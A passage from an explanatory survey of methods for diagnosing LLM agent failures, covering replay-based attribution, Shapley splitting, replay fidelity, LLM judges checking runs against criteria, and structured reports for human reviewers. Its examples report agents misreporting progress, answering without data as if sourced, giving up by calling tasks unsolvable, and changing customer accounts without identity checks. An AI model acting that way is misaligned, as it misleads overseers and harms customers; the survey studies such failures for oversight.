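Shah deals with this by choosing the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In the example this is step 2, because drawing step 3 again doesn't change anything. The rule also found the right step in a synthetic three-step run with a known cause. With too few continuations, though, the confidence interval around a real effect may include zero, and the rule may then pick an earlier step.

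The rule can only find decisions that might have gone differently. In the refund run, step 3 decided on €200 in all 20 replays of the original input, and the search would presumably return the same document every time. Re-running those steps therefore changes almost nothing, so the rule finds no responsible step. The clerk had to suspect the policy before she could find the cause by replacing it.

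### When two steps fail together

Now suppose the shop adds a second model that checks the amount after step 3. The shop overpays only if step 3 gets the amount wrong and the checker misses it. In the recorded run both went wrong, but if either model makes its decision again, it goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. (One of Shah's synthetic tests has this structure, and its total effect of 0.91 implies the same probability.)

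| Decisions kept as they were | Probability of overpaying |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only step 3's | 0.30 |
| Only the checker's | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Together, the two wrong decisions raised the probability of overpaying from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. If the clerk corrects one decision and leaves the other as it was, the probability falls from 1 to 0.3. Each decision then has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4, more than the total. This happens because correcting either decision could have prevented the same overpayment, so it is counted under both.

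Re-running the pipeline from each step onward gives different numbers, because re-running step 3 also re-runs the checker. Step 3 therefore gets the full 0.91, while the checker still gets 0.7. The point-of-commitment rule would then identify only the checker, even though the failure required both steps.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting by averaging over both orders. Keeping step 3's wrong decision adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the checker's decision is still open, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if the checker's decision is already wrong. The average is 0.455. The checker's value is the same, so the two add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 from random samples, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

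The shop could prevent all these overpayments by making either step fully reliable, so it should choose the cheaper repair. The equal split doesn't help it make that choice.

Shah tested the methods only on synthetic models with known answers, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. These tests are good evidence that the calculations are correct, but not that the methods work well on real agents.

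### Judging a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to compare 13 language models as investigators in a simulated online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. Some tasks closely resemble the refund case, as the agent has to work out compensation for late deliveries when an outdated policy appears alongside the current one. The shop's tools always give the same result for the same request and state, so the software can restore a run by repeating its earlier actions. It checks that every tool result matches the record exactly.

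Each of the 13 models read a failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the run, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue on its own five times. It also continued five times with the agent's original action, which Canale and Soulis call a paired placebo. The score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

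The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the software restored runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis could have been credited with a success rate of about 28%.

The test used 62 failures averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only persistent failures, where the agent had failed at least two of three new attempts at the task and succeeded at most one time in five when it restarted from its first irreversible action, so the results may not apply to one-off mistakes.

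Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, but at the highest setting Haiku 5.5 reached +47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because they contained several separate mistakes that a single action couldn't fix.

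One failed run had 44 steps and ended with a missing or incomplete email to a customer. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

| Proposed repair | Models | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
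| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Steps 42 and 43 are next to each other, so a benchmark that accepts near misses would score the two diagnoses almost equally. But the shop's automatic check had found no fault with the refunds, and the change at step 42 probably made a correct refund wrong. With the original refund left in place, the agent wrote the email again five times and succeeded three times.

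With five continuations, only large differences are detectable. Five successes versus one gives a p-value of about 0.05, while zero versus three gives about 0.17. The case against the change at step 42 therefore depends partly on the automatic check.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures during a run. A supervising model followed each run and was shown every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent took it. The supervisor could replace one of these actions, but it wasn't told whether the run would fail, and 25 of the 87 runs were successful ones.

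GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it explained the 62 failures afterwards but only +30.6 when it supervised the same runs live (p = 0.002). In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as an order, instead of correcting the action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs. Sol also tended to intervene early, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

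The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to Sol. Even so, a shop that wants a model to approve refunds should test it on that task, since its explanations of past mistakes may not predict how well it will perform.

### How other methods use replay

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test suspected causes of failure in teams of agents that work under an orchestrator. The system divides a failed run wherever the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each part, a language model suggests what went wrong and edits the plan or an instruction to correct it. The team then continues three times from the edited point. Between 17.6% and 49.0% of these continuations succeeded, depending on the tasks.

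Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the new instruction at least twice but make little progress. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file, and instructed the agent to open the file. The agent had already opened it, and the run failed again.

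In another case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for this. Ma and colleagues called the result inconclusive because the suspicion had not really been tested. When they later added the tool, the system solved the task. On one set of tasks, 57.6% of the suspicions were inconclusive, 21.2% were refuted, 16.2% were confirmed, and 5.1% led to some progress but not to success.

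*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps one by one instead of starting from a suspected one. A model writes up to three small corrections for a step, and the step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of them leads to success. The method keeps the smallest correction that works. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

The repairs for web-browsing tasks are less certain because the corrected runs were not carried out. Instead, a model predicted whether they would succeed. The researchers checked 30 such repairs from each of two sets of tasks and estimated that 90.9% and 86.2% were right. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the correct answer. Without that answer, the repair rate on those two sets fell by 21 and 6 percentage points.

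*AgenTracer* uses replay to produce labels for training a small model that reads traces. Another model, which knows the correct solution, corrects each step in turn until a correction makes the run succeed, and that step becomes the label. This method, together with planting errors in successful runs, produced over 2,000 labelled runs.

| Method | What it changes | How often it continues | How it scores |
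|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Any action, tool result, history or model | As often as the budget allows | Change in the probability of a bad outcome |
| Canale and Soulis | One action | Five times, plus five with the original action | Difference in success rate |
| Ma and colleagues | A plan or an instruction | Three times | Confirmed if at least two succeed |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | One step, with up to three corrections | Once per correction, or a prediction | 1 if any correction works, otherwise 0 |
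| *AgenTracer* | Each step in turn | Once per correction | Earliest correction that works |

If a method accepts a correction after one successful re-run, that success could easily be due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding from any step, with or without a correction. If the method tries one correction at each of the first five steps, at least one will seem to work in 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of runs. Re-running several times from the same step with the original action would reveal the problem, because the agent would succeed about as often without the correction.

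Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often a failed run succeeds by chance when it is repeated. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Up to three complete re-runs without any guidance repaired 6.9% of them. One targeted change at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. They also re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

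A re-run can succeed by luck while the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system had failed because it couldn't get the weather data. A complete re-run gave the accepted answer of 30%, but the system still had no data and, according to its output, relied on general patterns.

### Repairing a failure without finding its cause

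A successful replay shows that a change at one step can prevent the failure, but the failure may have started elsewhere. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund are both valid repairs under their score. An operator who only wants the run to succeed can use either, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure should start with step 5.

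The models' choices also show that these are separate questions. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. This was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth for causal repair.

If the clerk in the refund case forced step 3 to decide on €40, the run would succeed every time, even though step 3 had correctly followed the document it received. This change supplies the answer, so it would work whatever had caused the mistake. A better test gives step 3 the 2026 policy it should have received and lets the model work out the amount.

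How the clerk presents the new document also matters. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that a model openly corrected false claims from its own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers attributed the same words to a user, a tool or the model's memory. The clerk should therefore return the 2026 policy as a search result, as step 2 would have done, and not paste it into the instructions. When an edit makes the history much shorter or longer, she can also test filler text of the same length to see whether length alone changes the result.

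She also has to keep the history consistent with the world. If she restores the run after step 4 and edits only the messages, they will show a €40 payment while the bank still shows €200. Step 5 would then run in a situation that could never have arisen. To find out what the customer would have received, she needs to restart before the payment.

### Checking that the restored run is the same

Even an unchanged replay may differ from the original. Shah points out that a hosted model's output can vary at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most likely word, because tiny rounding differences depend on which other requests the server is processing. The software therefore reports how often a replay's actions match the original's. A model on the investigator's own computer repeated its actions exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

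Luan and colleagues reduce the variation by saving every reply from models and tools. During a replay, their system returns the saved replies until it reaches the step under investigation, and stops if a request differs from the recorded one. This reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete re-runs. The later steps still ran live, so their results could differ. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests.

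A saved state can also look complete when something is missing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a test in which tools failed at random and a fixed program took the place of a language model. The restored states matched the saved ones exactly, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

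The software had not saved its position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Five restored copies agreed with each other in every case because they all started from the same wrong position. An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not just with other replays. Once the researchers saved the position too, all 24 cases matched the original. The final grade had been the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

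How often a replay counts as faithful depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, databases and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched.

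Most of the extra mismatches were in text about when a login expired. When the comparison left out the printed text, the figures were 66 and 70. A difference in the login text doesn't matter when a program repeats fixed actions, but an agent that reads the text might react to it.

Two restored runs can pass all these checks and still behave differently afterwards. Liu and Lu restored one run by both methods, and both versions passed. They then logged out and tried to use an earlier login. In one version the login still worked and could create a playlist, but in the other the app rejected it. The two versions had stored different login credentials, which the checks did not cover.

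The clerk faces fewer problems because step 3 is a single model call, and she needs only its exact input to re-run it. Her main risk is that the provider has changed or withdrawn the model since December.

### Side effects and cost

If the clerk replayed step 4 of the refund run with the real payment tool, the shop would pay the customer again. She can stop before that step, as she did in her experiment, or connect the pipeline to a simulated tool. Returning the tool's saved reply is riskier, because if it records a €200 payment and the replay has produced a €40 refund, step 5 will receive contradictory information. Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

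Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restore to an earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) did this by repeating the saved clicks and keystrokes, but the replay sometimes diverged from the original run because the screen responded at a different speed. The study allowed up to three tries and left out cases where the replay failed.

Replay also takes a lot of compute. Running five continuations from each step of a 66-step run would require 330 partial runs, or 660 with the placebo. If the average partial run covers half the steps, the agent would take about 22,000 steps to explain one failure. If a developer first reads the trace and picks three suspects, she needs only 30 partial runs, including the placebo, but the right step has to be among the three.

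### Predicting the result of a replay

Predicting which steps a replay would show to be important takes less computation than running the replay. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a small statistical model trained on the results of earlier replays. The model uses 13 features of each event in a trace, such as how many other events connect to it, whether it was stored in memory, and how uncertain the agent was. The prediction takes milliseconds and requires no language model.

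On kinds of traces it was not trained on, the model's top five choices included most of the events that a replay would have ranked highest (a recall of 0.93). A simple weighted sum of the same features reached 0.73. Most of the traces came from question-answering and programming exercises that the researchers had converted into agent runs, so the model may do worse on a company's own pipeline. Its training replays also had no randomness.

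In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank the evidence for a step's contribution from weakest to strongest: signs of progress, such as a completed subgoal; evidence that a later step used the information; and a replay. They accept that hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services can make a replay impossible. An investigator may then have to settle for showing that the old policy reached step 3 and that the decision repeated the policy's wording.

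Cha and colleagues' predictions are most useful for deciding which steps to replay first. The clerk needed to know what step 3 would do with the 2026 edition of the policy, but the replays used to train the predictor removed events instead of replacing them. Removing the policy would not have answered her question, because without one, step 3 might have sent a colleague a request for help.

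## Comparing many runs against written criteria

Replay explains one run at a time. If the shop finds 300 wrong refunds in a month, its operator will want to know what they have in common, and she can't replay them all. She can compare them with runs that went well:

1. Write down what a good run does, such as using a policy that was valid on the order date.
2. Have a program or a language model check every run against each criterion and mark the violations.
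3. Compare how often failed and successful runs have each violation.
4. Read some of the runs to check the marks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents known as HAL, uses two ratios for the third step:

prevalence ratio = share of failed runs with the violation / share of successful runs with it

relative success = success rate with the violation / success rate without it

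A violation is worth investigating if it is much more common in failed runs than in successful ones, unless the criterion itself measures failure. In HAL's web-assistance tasks, 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful runs hit an "environmental barrier", a prevalence ratio of 24.5. But the criterion flagged runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs could hardly succeed.

### Marking runs with Docent, AgentPex or ordinary code

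HAL marked its runs with Docent, a tool from Transluce. A user starts with a vague description such as "cheating", and Docent helps turn it into a detailed procedure that an LLM judge can apply. For example, HAL's criterion for "verification" in web tasks was whether the agent checked its key results against an independent second source before answering. Transluce's Docent Agent can also compare whole groups of runs, and it cites the runs behind each claim so that a person can check it.

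AgentPex takes its criteria from the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) tested it on 424 simulated customer-service runs. For the airline agent, a language model extracted 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps. It also predicted a plan and a final result for each request. Other calls to the model then scored each run from 0 to 100 on each group of rules. The total is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score among the critical groups, so high scores on other rules can't offset a serious failure.

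In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two conflicting bookings. The agent did so and got full marks on the benchmark, which scores only the outcome. AgentPex gave the run 85 because the agent made subjective remarks, wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and never checked that the cancellations had worked. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

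Each check cost about $0.019 and took 139 seconds. At that price, the shop could check 10,000 runs a month for about $190. It could save some of that by using code for simple criteria, as Sharma and colleagues recommend for future tools:

| Criterion for the refund pipeline | Checked by | How |
|---|---|---|
| The policy was valid on the order date | Code | Compare the dates |
| A colleague approved any refund above €100 | Code | Look for an approval before the payment |
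| The amount matches the policy | Code, if the percentage has its own field | Multiply it by the order value |
| The pipeline asked for help with an unclear complaint | Judge | Read the complaint and the next action |
| The email gave the customer the real reason | Judge | Compare the email with the policy and the decision |

Criteria about wording are often harder to apply than they look. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find out how often agents refused cybersecurity tasks, but many refusals used other words. They then had a language model label the runs using four defined categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. While checking the labels, they noticed that some agents gave up by declaring a task unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of an indirect refusal.

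### What the failed airline runs had in common

Chaduvula and colleagues used this approach to compare explanations of single predictions with explanations of agents' runs. Their baseline for single predictions was the job-advertisement test, in which the simpler model had the more stable ranking of features. The explanations in that test made sense. For example, "software" pushed predictions towards IT, "accounting" pushed them away, and the ambiguous word "development" had almost no effect.

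For agents, they used two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent running on o4-mini handled 50 customer requests. In AssistantBench, a browser agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks on the web. A GPT-5 judge read each trace in Docent without seeing the score and marked violations of six criteria:

- **Intent alignment:** the actions serve the user's goal.
- **Plan adherence:** the agent keeps to a coherent plan.
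- **Tool correctness:** tool calls are valid.
- **Tool choice:** the agent picks a suitable tool.
- **State tracking:** its picture of the situation stays consistent from step to step.
- **Error recovery:** it notices failures and recovers from them.

The percentages they report for the airline runs imply these counts:

| Violation | Failed runs | Successful runs | Prevalence ratio | Success with it | Success without it |
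|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 10 of 19 | 6 of 31 | 2.7 | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Plan adherence | 4 of 19 | 4 of 31 | 1.6 | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Intent alignment | 12 of 19 | 13 of 31 | 1.5 | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Error recovery | 13 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Tool choice | 5 of 19 | 9 of 31 | 0.9 | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Tool correctness | 6 of 19 | 14 of 31 | 0.7 | 70.0% | 56.7% |

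State tracking stands out among the criteria. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that the agent's picture of the situation gradually drifts from reality until the agent can't recover. They may be right, but each run gets only one yes-or-no mark for state tracking, which doesn't show when the drift began or whether it grew.

They also write that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". This is a relative figure. The success rate was 37.5% in runs with inconsistent tracking and 73.5% in the others, a difference of 36 percentage points. The difference is an association, because nobody changed the agent's state tracking to test the effect. Even if the violations caused all of it, preventing all 16 would turn only about 16 × 0.36 ≈ 6 of the 19 failed runs into successes.

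The counts are also small. The relative success of 0.51 has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.99. If state tracking were unrelated to success, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A simple correction for testing six criteria raises that to about 16%.

The paper's outcome counts are also inconsistent. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but elsewhere the paper reports 28 and 22. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, the true prevalence ratio could be from 2.1 to 5.5, depending on how many of those three had a state-tracking violation.

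The benchmark's verdicts may be wrong too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, such as answers listed as correct that contradicted the airline's policy. Some of the 19 "failed" runs may therefore have been right.

AssistantBench adds very little, because only two of its 33 runs succeeded. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 17.39%, presumably because the benchmark awards partial scores.) The judge found a bad choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, so the prevalence ratio is infinite. But if tool choice had no connection with success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither success had this violation. The infinite ratio for plan adherence rests on a single failed run. Both successes violated intent alignment, so by the same reasoning,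 ignoring the user's goal would appear to help.

In a last experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues connected the two kinds of explanation. They reduced each airline run to its six marks, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to divide each prediction among the marks. Intent alignment had the highest average score (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and tool correctness (0.415). The other three averaged between 0.090 and 0.122.

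Intent alignment probably came first because its violations were more common. In a linear model, the average size of a yes-or-no feature's SHAP value is the size of its weight times 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs with the feature. That factor is 0.50 for intent alignment, which half of the runs violated, and 0.44 for state tracking. Dividing each feature's average SHAP size by its factor gives weights of about 0.95 and 0.97, so either violation changed the model's output by about the same amount.

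Chaduvula and colleagues accept that these scores explain the regression's predictions but not why a particular run failed. They applied SHAP to the agents only in this reduced form, so the experiment doesn't show how well SHAP would explain a single step.

### Turning a pattern into a cause

A violation can be common in failed runs because difficult tasks produce both violations and failures. Suppose the refund pipeline handles 100 simple complaints and 100 complicated ones:

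| Complaints | Failed runs with the violation | Successful runs with the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Complicated | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 31 of 70 (44%) | 29 of 130 (22%) |

The violation makes no difference within either group, but the prevalence ratio across all complaints is 2. Run length can mislead in the same way, since *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that agents generally took more steps on harder tasks and in failed runs.

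To deal with this, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared an agent's failures with its own successes on other tasks, but those tasks can differ in difficulty. It also compared different agents on the same task, but those agents can differ in ability. Comparing several runs of the same agent on the same task removes both problems. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses that comparison to find out how much of a monitor's apparent skill comes from recognising hard tasks. Chaduvula and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because they had only one run per task.

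The judge should also record the step at which each violation began, because a later violation can't have caused an earlier one. If an agent loses track of the booking after charging the wrong card, for example, the confusion didn't cause the wrong charge.

Repeated runs still can't establish a cause, because something else may have gone wrong in the runs with the violation. The shop needs an experiment for that. It could replay a sample of runs from just before the violation, with and without a correction. It could also add a check to the pipeline for a random half of new complaints and compare the failure rates, which would directly measure how much the check helps. HAL reports that replaying its failures with the errors corrected was beyond its computing budget.

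### When the judge is wrong

An LLM judge is more reliable on some criteria than on others. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria (a kappa of 0.89). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 for judging agents' final output, but only 0.48 for judging whether their plans for checking an explanation were sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans. Judging state tracking and plan adherence is probably closer to judging these plans than to judging final output.

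A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. *iOSWorld* (2026) had alternative judges rescore 128 runs, and the larger ones didn't agree more closely with people. One of them, GPT-5.4, rejected too many runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer longer runs and overlook calls to nonexistent tools or calls with wrong values.

Random mistakes usually pull the prevalence ratio towards 1, but a judge that can tell how a run ended may push it up. Chaduvula and colleagues hid the scores from their judge, but it could still infer failure from a trace that ends in an apology. Suppose 20% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones really have a violation, and the judge catches 80% of these. If it also wrongly marks 30% of the other failed runs but only 5% of the other successful ones, it will report violations in 40% of failures and 20% of successes, a ratio of 2 when the true ratio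 is 1.

The records the judge reads may also contain errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 of HAL's public airline records. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included actions that the grading program had taken to determine the correct result. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list contained the complete correct sequence of actions. A judge reading such a list might credit the agent with the grader's work. HAL's software had also recorded many runs as failures without grading them. Chaduvula and colleagues collected their traces with the same software, but Liu doesn't say whether either problem affected those traces.

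### Violations that make no difference

Some criteria mark behavior that is also common in successful runs. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), 51% of 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate a screen contained a detour or a loop. On HAL's scientific programming tasks, every successful run had a tool error, as did 97.7% of the failed ones. The error-recovery criterion in the airline study didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones either, since it marked 68% of each.

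Kirgis and colleagues recommend calculating these shares before anything else. If successful runs violate a criterion more often than failed ones, the criterion may be badly written or the benchmark may be faulty. The airline study's tool-correctness criterion showed this pattern. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that it caught minor, recoverable mistakes, though with 6 and 14 runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

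A violation that doesn't predict failure can still be serious. In AgentPex's results for Claude, 449 of 723 violations were messages that combined text with a tool call, which was probably harmless. The agent running on o4-mini had none of these, but it changed customers' accounts seven times without checking who they were. The shop's auditor would care about that even if every change was correct. The operator should keep one list of violations that predict failure and another of violations that the shop can't accept whatever the outcome.

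She should also check whether one mistake is causing high ratios under several criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that an invented value in a tool call can violate the rules for arguments, the predicted plan and the expected final result.

### Choosing which runs to read

People still need to read some runs to find criteria worth testing and to check the judge. Unusual runs are the most useful for finding criteria. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that nearly reached a step limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks whose outcome varied between attempts. Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faulty airline tasks by looking for those that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often.

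Checking the judge requires random samples of both marked and unmarked runs, and the people reading them shouldn't know which are which. HAL checked only marked runs, because missed violations are much harder to find in long transcripts. For three criteria, people agreed with 87% to 100% of the marks. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 marks for one group of rules and found no false alarms, but if one in five of the judge's marks were wrong, a sample of 13 would still contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. They checked only two runs that AgentPex had passed.

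The unmarked runs can change the picture completely. Suppose the judge marks 300 of the shop's 10,000 runs, and the staff read 50 marked and 50 unmarked ones. They confirm 40 of the 50 marks and find one missed violation. The estimated total is then:

0.80 × 300 + 0.02 × 9,700 = 240 + 194 = 434

By this estimate, the judge missed 45% of the violations, although 80% of its marks were right. But the estimate rests on one violation in 50 runs, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 1,000. If the staff have time for another 50 runs, they should read unmarked ones.

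## Writing an account that a person can act on

The clerk now has the trace, both policies and 80 re-runs of step 3. The head of customer service, whose staff maintain the policy store, has perhaps two minutes to read about the €200, so someone has to turn this material into a few sentences that she can check and act on.

### A report between the trace and the account

Vineis and colleagues compare what an agent treats as settled with the evidence in its trace. Their method puts a structured report between the trace and a language model's summary, instead of the obvious shortcut of having the model summarize the trace directly.

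A language model drafts the report requirement by requirement and step by step. It separates "internal" evidence, which the agent itself wrote, such as a reflection or the text it sent to a tool, from "external" evidence, which came back to the agent, such as a search result. Ordinary code then removes entries without a valid reference to the trace and assigns the labels. The model that puts the report into words receives only the report and is instructed not to add anything.

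Behaviour, internal evidence and external evidence are each a yes or a no, which makes eight combinations, four of them mismatches. In one mismatch, which Vineis and colleagues call "ungrounded", the agent acts as if a requirement had been met but the trace contains no evidence for it. In the other three, there is evidence but the agent acts as if there weren't.

For the refund run, one row of the report would look like this:

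| Requirement | Treated as met? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the policy in force on the order date | Yes, step 3 sets the refund from the document it received | None | None, since step 2 returned the 2025 edition without checking dates | Ungrounded |

This row exists only if the requirement is on the list. A model given a complaint about a late parcel might instead write "find the refund percentage", which the 2025 policy satisfies. The shop should therefore write its standing requirements itself and add them to those the model derives from each complaint.

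The labels have two other weaknesses. An agent's own words count as evidence, so if step 3 had written "this policy is current", the label could change to "self grounded", which doesn't count as a mismatch. A careful reader would also check the rows with that label. The evidence columns also don't separate a missing date from a wrong one. They show "none" both when nothing in the trace shows which policy applied and when the trace shows an expired policy, although the second is much more alarming.

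### How much the report helps

Vineis and colleagues ran their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. They used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to write all the reports and accounts, so the differences between methods can't be due to one method using a stronger model.

A person wrote the reference reports for 32 of the traces by hand. An automatic report's score is the share of the reference's entries that it reproduced. The staged method scored 0.816 on average, and a single prompt asking the model to fill in the whole report scored 0.061. One wrong detail, such as a pointer to the wrong passage, made the whole entry count as wrong, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the content was false. Still, 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero, and none of the staged reports did.

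The staged method scored lowest, at 0.644, on older traces that mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show its tool calls explicitly. It scored 0.842 and 0.904 on traces from the two agents that Vineis and colleagues built. Better logging probably explains some of that gap.

People and an LLM judge then rated the finished accounts. These are the shares with a positive overall rating:

| How the account was made | People | LLM judge |
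|---|---|---|
| Staged report, then account | 97% | 91% |
| Single-prompt report, then account | 55% | 68% |
| Account straight from the trace | 22% | 83% |

The model judge rated most of the plain summaries favorably, although people disliked most of them. It rejected only three of the 18 that people rejected, so a company that lets a model approve its explanations could send out many bad ones. The judge did much better when it could compare an account with the staged report, catching 14 of the 16 accounts that people had found unfaithful to the trace.

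The second row shows that an account's quality comes from the report behind it. The same model wrote the accounts in the first two rows with the same instructions, and people found 90% of those in the second row faithful to their reports, but the reports themselves were poor. An account can match its source closely and still mislead if nobody has checked the source.

The human sample is small. The 32 traces come from only 12 questions, and the 22% is five of 23 summaries. The paper's appendix gives 31% for the same kind of summary, which is also far below 97% and would fit eight of 26. The three extra summaries may be ones the judge hadn't rated, but the paper doesn't explain the difference or say how many people did the rating.

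A bigger limitation is that all the tasks were question answering. None of the agents paid anyone or changed a customer's account, and the raters only had to say whether an explanation was satisfactory, not use it to repair anything.

### Tools for developers who want to look for themselves

A developer may prefer a tool that makes the trace easier to explore over a finished account. Researchers have tested two such tools with developers. The results are encouraging on speed and comfort but provide little evidence of whether people reached the right diagnosis.

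*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that shows the messages a team of agents exchanged. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows each new attempt as a branch beside the original.

In the first part of the study, six people each looked for errors in two failed runs, one with 71 messages and one with 90. They had the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the diagram for the other. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything.

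Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Two succeeded. The group made 24 edits, 14 of which gave an agent more specific instructions. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but they were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference, because the agents might have behaved differently on a second attempt even without it. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times, which is the precaution the clerk took with step 3.

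*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a run in three layers without changing it. The top layer lists the agents' plans, with the reasons they gave for changing them, and marks each action as completed, failed or not started. Clicking on an action opens a list of its operations, and clicking on an operation opens the raw log.

Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and another with a plain chronological log, with 20 minutes for each:

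| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three readers of a run named | 20% | 58% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. But Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the extra failures were real. The participants also didn't try out any repairs. Higher agreement is a good sign only if the summary is right, because three people who read the same wrong summary will also agree.

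One participant used such a summary well. The agents had reported progress after changing their plan, but she couldn't see any, so she opened the log. They had apparently judged their progress without considering everything they had learned under the earlier plan. The status mark was wrong but still useful, because she could check it against the log.

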